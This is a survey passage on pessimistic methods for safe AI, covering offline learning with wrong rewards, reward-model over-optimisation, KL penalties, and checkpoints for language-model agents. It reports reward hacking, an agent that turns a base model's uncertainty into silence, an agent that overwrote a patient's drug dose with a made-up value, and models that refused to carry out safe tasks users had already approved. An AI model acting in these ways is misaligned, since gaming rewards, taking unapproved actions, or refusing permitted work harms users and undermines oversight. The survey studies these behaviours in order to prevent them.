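A small grid containing a key and some lava illustrates this. The record was poor, and it stopped whenever the recorded agent touched the lava. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic learner reached the key with all three wrong rewards, because that was the only way to remain within the record indefinitely. Behaviour cloning failed because it imitated each recorded step without accounting for where the record would end.

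For each of 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a competent program and 100 by the same program with random noise added. On the peg-insertion task, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward. But on the drawer-opening task, behaviour cloning succeeded 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and only 35% with zero reward.

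In these tasks, Li and colleagues had marked each success as an end state in which the agent could remain forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. They point out that the original data, without those marks, would not generally have had a helpful bias. The agents therefore received information about the goal from how the recorded attempts ended rather than from the reward.

### When the survival instinct fails

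The effect depends on there being few ways to stay within the record. The hopper's medium-replay record contains many different policies, including some that stay upright without getting anywhere. PSPI kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps with both the true and the reversed reward, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and only 31.0 with the reversed one. The hopper earns points for every step it is upright and for moving forward, so the agent trained on the reversed reward had probably learned to stand almost still, which the record allowed and the reversed reward favored over moving forward.

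The half-cheetah record has no helpful bias, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps and longer recordings therefore can't be a sign of better behaviour. With wrong rewards, most methods did no better than behaviour cloning. On the medium-expert record, which mixes medium and expert behaviour, ATAC scored 41.0 with the reversed reward. The average score of the medium record alone is almost exactly the same, so the agent seems to have picked out the worse half of the data and copied it.

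More varied data therefore make offline learning more sensitive to a bad reward. Li and colleagues note that this goes against the common advice to collect records as varied as possible. The variety that lets the learner find better policies with a correct reward also gives it more ways to do harm with a wrong one.

Deleting the falls also makes some of the comparisons less clear. A recorded fall can act as an end state, so if the falls are left in, an agent could stay within the record by falling. On the hopper's random record, the deletions alone raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards. On the walker's medium record, the deletions cut conservative Q-learning's score with the true reward from 81.4 to 2.1, so its low scores with wrong rewards on that record are weak evidence about the rewards. Li and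 colleagues suspect that conservative Q-learning's training became unstable without the signals that an episode had ended.

The decision transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the hopper's medium record with all four kinds of reward. It isn't pessimistic, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may be insensitive to rewards because it doesn't explicitly maximise them. Evidently an agent can be unaffected by a wrong reward without being pessimistic, if it mostly imitates. On the hopper, pessimism raised the score from about 63 to over 90.

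The main caveat is that Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose how pessimistic each method should be. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings, kept the one that scored best on the true reward, and reran it with ten new random seeds. A designer who had only the wrong reward couldn't choose this way, so the results show only that a suitable level of pessimism existed for these datasets.

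The experiments also weaken some of the evidence for offline methods in general. ATAC did better on the hopper's medium record without the rewards, so a good score there doesn't show that a method has learned from them. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train their methods on wrong rewards, to see how much of a method's performance comes from the rewards and how much from the record.

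### Harm inside the record

Offline learning prevents unsafe exploration during training, and pessimism keeps the finished policy close to recorded behaviour. This protects against side effects that don't appear in the record, but the policy can still learn harmful behaviour that was recorded and earns reward.

Producing the record for offline training can also involve risk, because a learner can only know that an action is worth taking if someone once took it. In a hospital, doctors produced the record by treating patients. If they were careful, the learner benefits from their care at no further risk. The simulated hoppers fell over thousands of times to produce their records, and a real robot might not survive that many falls.

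If people know which recorded behaviour was harmful, they can delete it. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets of simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. They removed the moments labelled dangerous and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. In theory, if the remaining record contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within it, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will very probably stay safe too.

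ATAC stayed within the permitted level of danger on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety method for each task, which could learn from the full record, stayed within it on 7. This is a good result for such a simple procedure. But on the four tasks where the robot had to drive in circles, ATAC and PSPI both reached about 2 to 6 times the limit. The theory does not account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the record, and Li and colleagues suspect that it is hard to learn any safe policy from the circle data.

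Somebody has to recognise harmful moments to delete them, and a designer who never thought of flowers won't have labelled the trips across the flower bed. The missing labels don't matter if the gardener whose trips the robot learns from always walked round the bed. The robot then has no data on crossing it and will keep to the path, even if the reward function rewards the short cut more.

Suppose instead that the gardener often cut across. The reward function gives 8 for each crossing, rewards can range from −20 to 8, and the familiar path has a known value of 5. Hoeffding's margin is 28 times as wide as it would be for rewards between 0 and 1. After four recorded crossings, the lower bound for the short cut is about −11, so the robot stays on the path. After 161 recorded crossings, the lower bound passes 5, and the robot will cross every day.

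This protection lasts longer than that of Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, which ends once the mentor has crossed the flowers a single time, but it fails for the same reason. The margin measures how well the robot knows the written reward, so more records of people trampling flowers make the robot more certain of a reward that was wrong from the start. The most common side effects are likely to have the best coverage in the data, and therefore the least protection from the margin.

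Correcting the reward function afterwards may not be enough either. Li and colleagues warn that an offline learner can pick up social biases from its data, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove them. The survival instinct keeps a learner close to the behaviour in its data even when the reward favours something else, so it preserves bad behaviour as well as good. If every recorded trip crosses the flower bed, a robot with a perfect reward function will still cross it, because it has never seen anyone take the path around.

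## Language models: cautious reward models and agents that abstain

Developers train chatbots partly on a fixed record of human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is a proxy reward learned from the comparisons rather than written by hand. It is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, but training reinforces any answer that scores well, including one that the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

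Researchers call the result over-optimisation. As training continues, the score keeps rising, but the real quality of the answers rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and training a second reward model on its judgements. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that real reward in these experiments follows roughly an upside-down parabola as the language model moves away from its starting point.

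### Several reward models instead of one

The first pessimistic remedy was to train several reward models and distrust any answer they disagreed about. Suppose three of them score two answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Answer B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 6.2 |

Answer B has the higher mean, but answer A does better on both cautious scores. Coste and colleagues proposed both cautious scores for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They pointed out that averaging is not conservative, because one model that badly overrates an answer can raise the mean. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

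That condition often fails. Suppose all three models overrate answers formatted as lists, and give a worthless list 9, 9 and 8. Its lowest score is 8 and its variance is small, so both cautious rules prefer it to A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this kind of failure in practice. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, but the language model still learned several ways to exploit them, because every model in the group made similar mistakes.

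They also found that groups whose members had gone through separate pretraining runs generalised better than groups whose members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned from a large body of text (pretraining), and developers then adjust it on human comparisons (fine-tuning).

Separate pretraining is extremely expensive, and even running several large reward models at once takes a lot of memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looked for a measure of uncertainty that designers could add to a single trained reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) kept several reward models but had them share one large network, each with only a small final layer of its own, and took the lowest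 score. But models that share a network probably share many of its errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which groups of models with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted exploitation better than groups that differed only in the final layer.

### Choosing among many answers

More recent work applies pessimism after training, when the language model answers a question. A common method, Best-of-N, has the model write N answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance of finding one that the reward model scores far too highly.

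Suppose 9.9% of a model's answers are good and score 0.9, and 90% are mediocre and score 0.5. The remaining 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them a perfect 1. With N = 45, Best-of-N returns a good answer about 95% of the time. With N = 8,192, the sample almost always contains a worthless answer, and Best-of-N returns one because it has the highest score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a method that avoids this. It chooses the policy π that maximises

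$$E_{\pi}[\hat r]-\frac{k}{2}\,E_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score for answer y, π_ref is the original language model and k is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows quickly if the new policy makes a rare answer much more common. Its solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\times\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{k}\right)$$

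Here λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, k = 0.04 gives a λ of about 0.5. The mediocre answers disappear, the good ones become about 10 times as common, and the worthless ones about 12.5 times as common.

| Method | Good answer | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Best of 45 | 94.7% | 4.4% |
| Best of 8,192 | 0.03% | 99.97% |
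| Pessimistic method, k = 0.04 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

To approximate the ideal policy, the algorithm draws N answers and uses them to estimate λ. It then considers them in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to how much more common it should become, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger N only brings the result closer to the ideal policy, so extra computation can't reduce performance below a fixed lower bound.

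The method is pessimistic because its penalty reflects how wrong the reward model could be. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers. The average error on a new policy's answers can't be much larger than ε if the policy stays close to the original model, but it could be many times larger if the policy concentrates on answers the original model rarely gives. The squared penalty accounts for that possibility. The squared distance in conservative Q-learning has a similar role.

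Huang and colleagues proved that in some problems the loss from Best-of-N grows with the square root of N. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε to the power ⅔, while the pessimistic method's shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε, the reward model's error, fell a thousandfold, the guarantee for Best-of-N would improve by a factor of 100 and the guarantee for the pessimistic method by a factor of 1,000. No method can achieve a better rate than the pessimistic one. Its guarantee still depends on coverage, here meaning how often the original model produces good answers by itself, and the ideal k depends on quantities the designer doesn't know.

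Their experiments compared the two methods with N = 8,192 on school arithmetic (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions (MMLU) and harder mathematics (MATH). The table shows how much, in per cent, each method raised the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The reward models range from 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

| Test and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
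| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, Best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, Best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, Best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error overlap in all except one. The exception is GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where Best-of-N made the language model worse than it was with no selection. The comparisons also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best k they found for the pessimistic method but didn't adjust N for Best-of-N. They suspect that the differences were small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and in that case their theory predicts that Best-of-N can do nearly as well.

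*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to Best-of-N in another way. It builds on random network distillation, a method from exploration research. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict its outputs on familiar data. The second network's errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, so an exploring agent can use them as a reward for novelty, while a cautious method uses them as a penalty. The paper proves that this penalty improves on Best-of-N in a simplified setting, but states that the setting is not a realistic model of language or of reward models.

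### Staying close to an imitator

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation with another penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the base policy ρ:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

If the base model would do something with probability q, a policy that always does it has a divergence of −ln q from the base model, measured in units called nats. For example, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,026 gives a divergence of 10 nats. If the base model would never do something, the divergence is infinite, so in principle the penalty rules that behaviour out.

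However, nobody can use real people as the base policy. The base is a model trained to imitate what people write, and it must give some probability to things people would never do, because its data can't rule them out. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 0.5% of the time. The imitator is very close to people, and a policy that also presses the button 0.5% of the time matches the imitator exactly, but the divergence between that policy and people is infinite.

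Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be disastrous in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, whose hypotheses about human behaviour include every computer program that makes predictions. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward.

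No data from before E can distinguish the copy from the original, as with μ_E in Cohen and Hutter's proof. Their agent planned for the worst case, so the copy made it cautious. An imitator instead averages over its hypotheses, so the copy leads it to assign some probability to reward-seeking behaviour, which the agent can exploit.

If the copy's program is Δ bits longer than the original, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). The agent can therefore switch to that policy and follow it indefinitely with a total divergence of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 100, this limit is about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps. Δ depends on how many bits it takes to describe E, the reward and one further number related to the imitator's past predictions, not on how careful the people in the data were.

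More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so E takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

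They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released without training on human preferences. The agent plays a teacher who chats with a student. Mixtral writes the student's replies and also serves as the agent's base policy. Another program scores how positive each reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent has a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

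With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of the nats in the first few messages, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has fallen silent. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies and therefore more reward into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough to change the spacing, but it used almost all of them to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

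Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from their imitator. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the untrained model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

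They then lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, so the divergence per token fell. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A low average divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring.

The experiment involved only six agents and one base model, and a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe. The result also doesn't show that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which is a step in the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. But the experiment does show an agent turning an imitator's slight uncertainty into a consistent policy.

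As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. Suppose that, given the training data, there is a 99% chance that people would never take some action in a new situation and a 1% chance that they always would. An ordinary imitator gives the action a probability of 1%, so an agent can always take it with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy. A pessimistic imitator gives it zero, so no finite KL limit allows the agent to take it.

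If the true description of human behaviour is among the retained hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than people would, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. The imitator again assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

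Nobody knows how to build this imitator for language models. A group of ordinary models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Eisenstein and colleagues' results on shared errors are a good reason for that hesitation.

### Acting too soon

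A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it. A language-model agent can do harm directly because it can use tools, such as a program that deletes files or sends payments. In test runs that the UK AI Security Institute described in August 2026, agents acted on outside systems without permission, so trying the action was itself the side effect.

Most failures are much more ordinary. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies agents on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate, but many leave out something important.

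In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, first tried to change the order without reading any of the patient's documents. After an error message, it found the existing order for 1,000 milligrams and overwrote it with a made-up dose of 1,500. It scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

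All 19 open-weight models in the study tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. None scored above 1.8 for safety on the scale of 0 to 3 when Qwen 3 32B was the judge. OpenAI's newer models did much better. GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 for safety and GPT-4.1 scored 1.77, though both scored 2.60 for helpfulness. At least on these tasks, an agent can become safer without becoming less helpful.

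Plaut's own training did not achieve this. He trained four open-weight models on pairs of better and worse attempts, judged by safety, helpfulness or both. Safety training made the models safer, and 84% of the gains survived later training for helpfulness. After safety training, the Qwen model asked the user to confirm the new dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. But across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, in a fairly close linear relationship (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). Training on both at once led to the same trade-off. The training data did include attempts that scored well on both, typically because the agent had first used its tools to gather information. Plaut doesn't know why the models failed to learn this strategy, although the data for joint training were limited.

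### Measuring when agents stop

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame the way developers evaluate agents. Most tests reward only a completed task, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may get nothing. They propose that an agent pause when it lacks a required detail, can't confirm the current situation, or doesn't have the user's approval for a commitment. It should name what is missing and ask for it, run a limited check, or hand over to a person.

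The experiment tested seven models on simulated tasks in personnel administration and computer operations. In 120 scenarios, something was missing and the agent was supposed to stop. In another 24, the user had supplied everything and the agent was supposed to go ahead. Each model worked under three conditions: no instructions about pausing, instructions in its prompt, and a checkpoint outside the model that examined each tool call before it ran. The checkpoint looked for missing details, checked the state of the system, and used a separate copy of GPT-4o to judge whether the user had approved the action.

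In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the checkpoint stopped the action. The second is the percentage of safe scenarios in which the agent did its job.

| Model | No instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
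| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

Without instructions, the models stopped in between half and four fifths of the hazardous scenarios. Stopping more often didn't always mean better judgement, because the two Claude models also refused to go ahead in most of the safe scenarios, even though the user had explicitly approved the action.

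Written instructions made every model stop more often, but their effect on safe tasks varied widely. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks without instructions and only one with them, because it kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. GPT-5.4-mini and the two Gemini models completed more safe tasks with instructions than without them.

For every model, the checkpoint stopped more hazardous actions than any other setup tested. Six of the seven models also completed more safe tasks with it than with no instructions, while Llama completed fewer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suspect that in most of the remaining hazardous cases, the agent refused without calling a tool, so the checkpoint never ran.

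These figures are the most direct evidence here of what is lost when an agent stops, but they are rough. With 24 safe tasks, a result of 22 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 98%. A language model produced most of the scenarios by rewriting 24 originals, so they are not really independent. Someone also has to specify in advance which details and approvals each tool needs, which is manageable for a few tools but hard for hundreds.

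### A certificate for each action

The checkpoint goes through a list of conditions and treats any it can't confirm as a reason to stop. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) frames the same idea in terms of possible worlds, which makes it very similar to the pessimistic agents described earlier.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and send a note when it has finished. The agent's memory contains a folder name and a recipient's address, but both may be out of date. In one possible world, both are still correct. In another, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would be harmful. In a third, somebody has tampered with the recipient's address, and the note would go to the wrong person.

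SafeCommit lets the agent act only if the action is safe in every world it still considers plausible. Write S(a, ω) = 1 if action a is safe in world ω and 0 if it isn't, and W for the set of plausible worlds. The agent may act only if

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\omega\in W}\ S(a,\omega)=1$$

This is maximin applied to safety instead of value. If several actions pass, the agent picks the most useful one, taking into account how severe its side effects would be. If none passes, it looks for an easy, harmless check that would rule out the worlds that keep an action from passing. For example, it could look up who owns the folder, which is more useful than asking the user "are you sure?". If no check is worth doing, the agent waits, refers the decision to a person or gives up.

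Cohen and Hutter's agent uses posterior probabilities, which depend on a prior, to decide which worlds are plausible. SafeCommit instead uses past cases whose true world is known. It scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence, then sets a limit based on the scores of the true worlds in the past cases. With 2,000 past cases and a target risk of 5%, the limit is the 1,901st lowest of those scores, and SafeCommit keeps every world that scores at or below it. If new cases resemble the old ones, the worlds it keeps include the true one at least 95% of the time. An approved action can be unsafe only when the true world is missing, so the risk is at most 5%.

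Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a controlled simulator, with a target risk of 5%. Each case has three to six possible worlds and three possible actions, and every check gives a correct answer.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Cases with no action | Checks per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
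| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Without checks, the worst-case rule was safe mainly because the agent did nothing in more than half of the cases. Allowing up to two checks solved this problem without making the agent noticeably less safe. But a single check chosen at random achieved most of the same improvement, probably more because the simulated checks were easy than because of the rule. Akewar and Ranjan describe the experiment as a test of the mechanism and don't expect the same figures from real agents, which would have to infer the possible worlds from messy records.

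The main weakness is a familiar one: the true world may be missing from the agent's list. When Akewar and Ranjan left it off in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. Extra checks can't fix this, because they only distinguish between worlds on the list. The rule also relies on a correct account of what is safe in each world. If the designer never thought of flowers, driving over them will count as safe in every world.

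The 5% risk also applies to each decision separately. An agent that ran a 5% risk at each of 20 independent decisions would do something unsafe 64% of the time. Designers can set a lower target, but they need more past cases to do so. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million by this method, they would need about a million cases in which the truth is known.

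## Whether one principle covers both problems

The table compares the six approaches described so far.

| Approach | What the agent is unsure of | Hypotheses that count | Rule of choice | Fallback | Guarantee | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The reward | Sampled reward functions that fit what the designer wrote | Best worst case | The starting state, or terrain like that in training | None | Side effects |
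| Pessimistic Bayesian agent | Dynamics and reward | The most probable world-models, up to a share β | Best worst case | A mentor | Probably never the first to cause an event that is easy enough to check | Both |
| Golden Handcuffs | Dynamics and reward | Every world that a program can describe | Highest expected value, with rewards as low as −L | One or more mentors | Never the first to cause an event that is simple enough for L | Both |
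| Asking for help | What the mentor would do | Policies in a known class | Imitate the mentor, and ask in unfamiliar situations | A mentor | Risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's in long runs | Both |
| Offline learning | The value of rarely recorded actions | Values that fit the record | Highest lower bound | Recorded behaviour | Nearly matches any policy that the record covers well | Unsafe exploration, and side effects that the record lacks |
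| Language models | The quality of an answer, or the state of the world | Several reward models, or the worlds that fit the evidence | Best lowest score, or act only if safe in every world | The original model, a check or a person | For SafeCommit, a limit on the share of unsafe decisions | Both |

### One rule for two doubts

An agent compares policies by their value, and neither the reward nor the dynamics can affect its choice in any other way. For a single decision, the value of action a is

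$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,R(s)$$

where P(s | a) is the probability that a leads to outcome s, and R(s) is the reward for that outcome. Doubt about P and doubt about R both turn into doubt about V. A rule that looks only at V can't tell them apart, which is why the garden robot had to treat the flowers and the ice alike.

Treating the two problems together can also catch risks that separate checks miss. Suppose the short cut crosses the flower bed and then the frozen pond. There is a 6% chance that the designer loves the flowers and, independently, a 6% chance that the ice is thin. If the robot kept separate lists of hypotheses about rewards and dynamics, and were 90% pessimistic about each, it would ignore both dangers, because the harmless hypothesis has 94% of the weight on each list. On a combined list, the harmless world has only 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%, of the weight, which leaves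 nearly 12% for worlds where something goes wrong. The robot has to include at least one of those worlds to reach 90%, so it stays on the path. Cohen and Hutter use a combined list, since each of their world-models predicts both observations and rewards.

Ebtekar and Cohen claim outright that one principle covers both problems. They cite García and Fernández's survey for the dangers of the environment and one by Russell (2022) for alignment with people, and say that their agent handles both by giving novelty a negative value. In a new situation, the agent may harm itself because its world-model is wrong, or harm people because its reward no longer matches what they want. The agent doesn't need to identify which has happened, and it can't exploit a flaw in the reward in situations its mentors would never enter.

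They connect this to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is ignorance about situations one has no model for at all. Some other methods decide when to defer by comparing the success rates of the program and a human expert, which requires a track record in that kind of situation. Novelty is useful for deciding when to defer if no such record exists.

This is a convincing argument about how an agent should choose when it has both kinds of doubt. It doesn't establish whether the agent will have the right doubts, or how those doubts will change as it learns.

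### A robot with no doubts

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a house, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot knows that taking this route will break the vase. It is unsure only how much its designer minds delay, so it has two candidate reward functions. Both give 10 for a delivery, but one subtracts 0.5 for each step and the other subtracts 1. Neither assigns any value to vases. The direct route takes 6 steps and the detour takes 8.

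| | Delay costs 0.5 | Delay costs 1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Detour | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The robot breaks the vase under either rule. Pessimism even widens the gap between the routes from 1.5 points to 2, because lateness is the only bad outcome the robot considers.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) says that safe reinforcement learning can still lead to arbitrarily bad policies if the objective is wrong. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point. A risk penalty can keep a robot from getting trapped or damaged, but it gives the robot no reason to spare anything that the reward function ignores.

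Inverse reward design was meant to supply the missing doubt, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. Suppose the training house had a vase too, and Alice forgot about it there. If she doesn't care about vases, the direct route is worth 7 to her and the detour 6. If the vase is worth 5 to her, the direct route is worth only 2 and the detour is still worth 6. Suppose also that she could have written only two reward functions, one for each route, and that κ = 1. The probability that she writes the one for the direct route, which breaks the vase, is then about 0.73 if she doesn't care about vases and 0.018 if she does. A robot that started with even odds would treat her oversight as evidence and end up about 98% sure that she doesn't care about vases.

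A defender of pessimism can answer that the robot's list of hypotheses was too short. If the list includes every world in which some simple event ends all reward, nobody has to think of vases, because "a vase breaks" is one of those events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent with such a list would leave breaking the first vase to its mentor. A second answer comes from offline learning, where doubt about behaviour missing from the data can outweigh even a reversed reward, as it did for the hopper.

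These answers show that doubt about outcomes can partly stand in for doubt about rewards. But the first needs a list so long that nobody can run the agent, and the second needs a good record. The versions people can run today use a few reward models or a short list of possible worlds, which could easily leave out vases.

### Charging for change

Impact penalties take a different approach. They charge the agent for large changes to its surroundings, even when it has no doubts at all. Krakovna and colleagues use a total reward of

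$$r-k\,d(s;s')$$

where r is the ordinary reward and k is the strength of the penalty. The distance d compares the agent's state s with a baseline s′, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing. Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(\text{reach}(s',y)-\text{reach}(s,y),\,0\big)$$

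S is the set of all states. In the simplest version, reach(s, y) is 1 if the agent can get from s to y and 0 if it can't. In another version, states that take longer to reach count for less.

Suppose the house has 50 places where the robot can stand, and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 100 states. Breaking the vase makes 50 of them unreachable, so d is 0.5. With k = 10, the robot would lose 5 points for breaking the vase, so it takes the detour, which loses it only 1 or 2. If the same robot could earn 50 points for an omelette, it would still break the eggs. Krakovna and colleagues use vases and omelettes to explain why they prefer to penalize irreversible actions rather than ban them.

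Krakovna and colleagues wanted the side-effect penalty to grow with the damage, so that breaking a hundred vases would bring a larger penalty than breaking one. The penalty does grow, but not by much if every state counts equally. With 100 vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable. Breaking the second rules out another quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth. The penalty for breaking all hundred is therefore only about twice the penalty for breaking the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but designers would then have to find out which states those are.

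Turner and colleagues developed a more general penalty, called attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of auxiliary reward functions and charges the agent for changing how well it could do on them:

$$R(s,a)-k\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect from then on if its goal were auxiliary function i. Suppose there are three such functions, and the robot could earn 10 on each after doing nothing. After breaking the vase, it could earn 10, 4 and 11. The sizes of the changes add up to 7, so with k = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/30, or about 0.16. In the tests, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduced that by 0.4%, so a two-step detour would lower the reward by less than 0.01.

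Turner and colleagues assume that designers will notice mistakes and correct the reward function. By then, the agent may have already done something that makes the corrected goal unreachable. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue other goals makes this less likely, even if nobody knows the right goal.

The auxiliary functions can even be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve others, much as going hiking makes it harder to get to the airport quickly.

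They tested the penalties on five gridworlds. In each, the agent could do its job well or cause a particular kind of harm.

| | Wedging a box in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling an off switch | Putting a rescued vase back in danger | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
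| Attainable utility, no model of the world | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, perfect model | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

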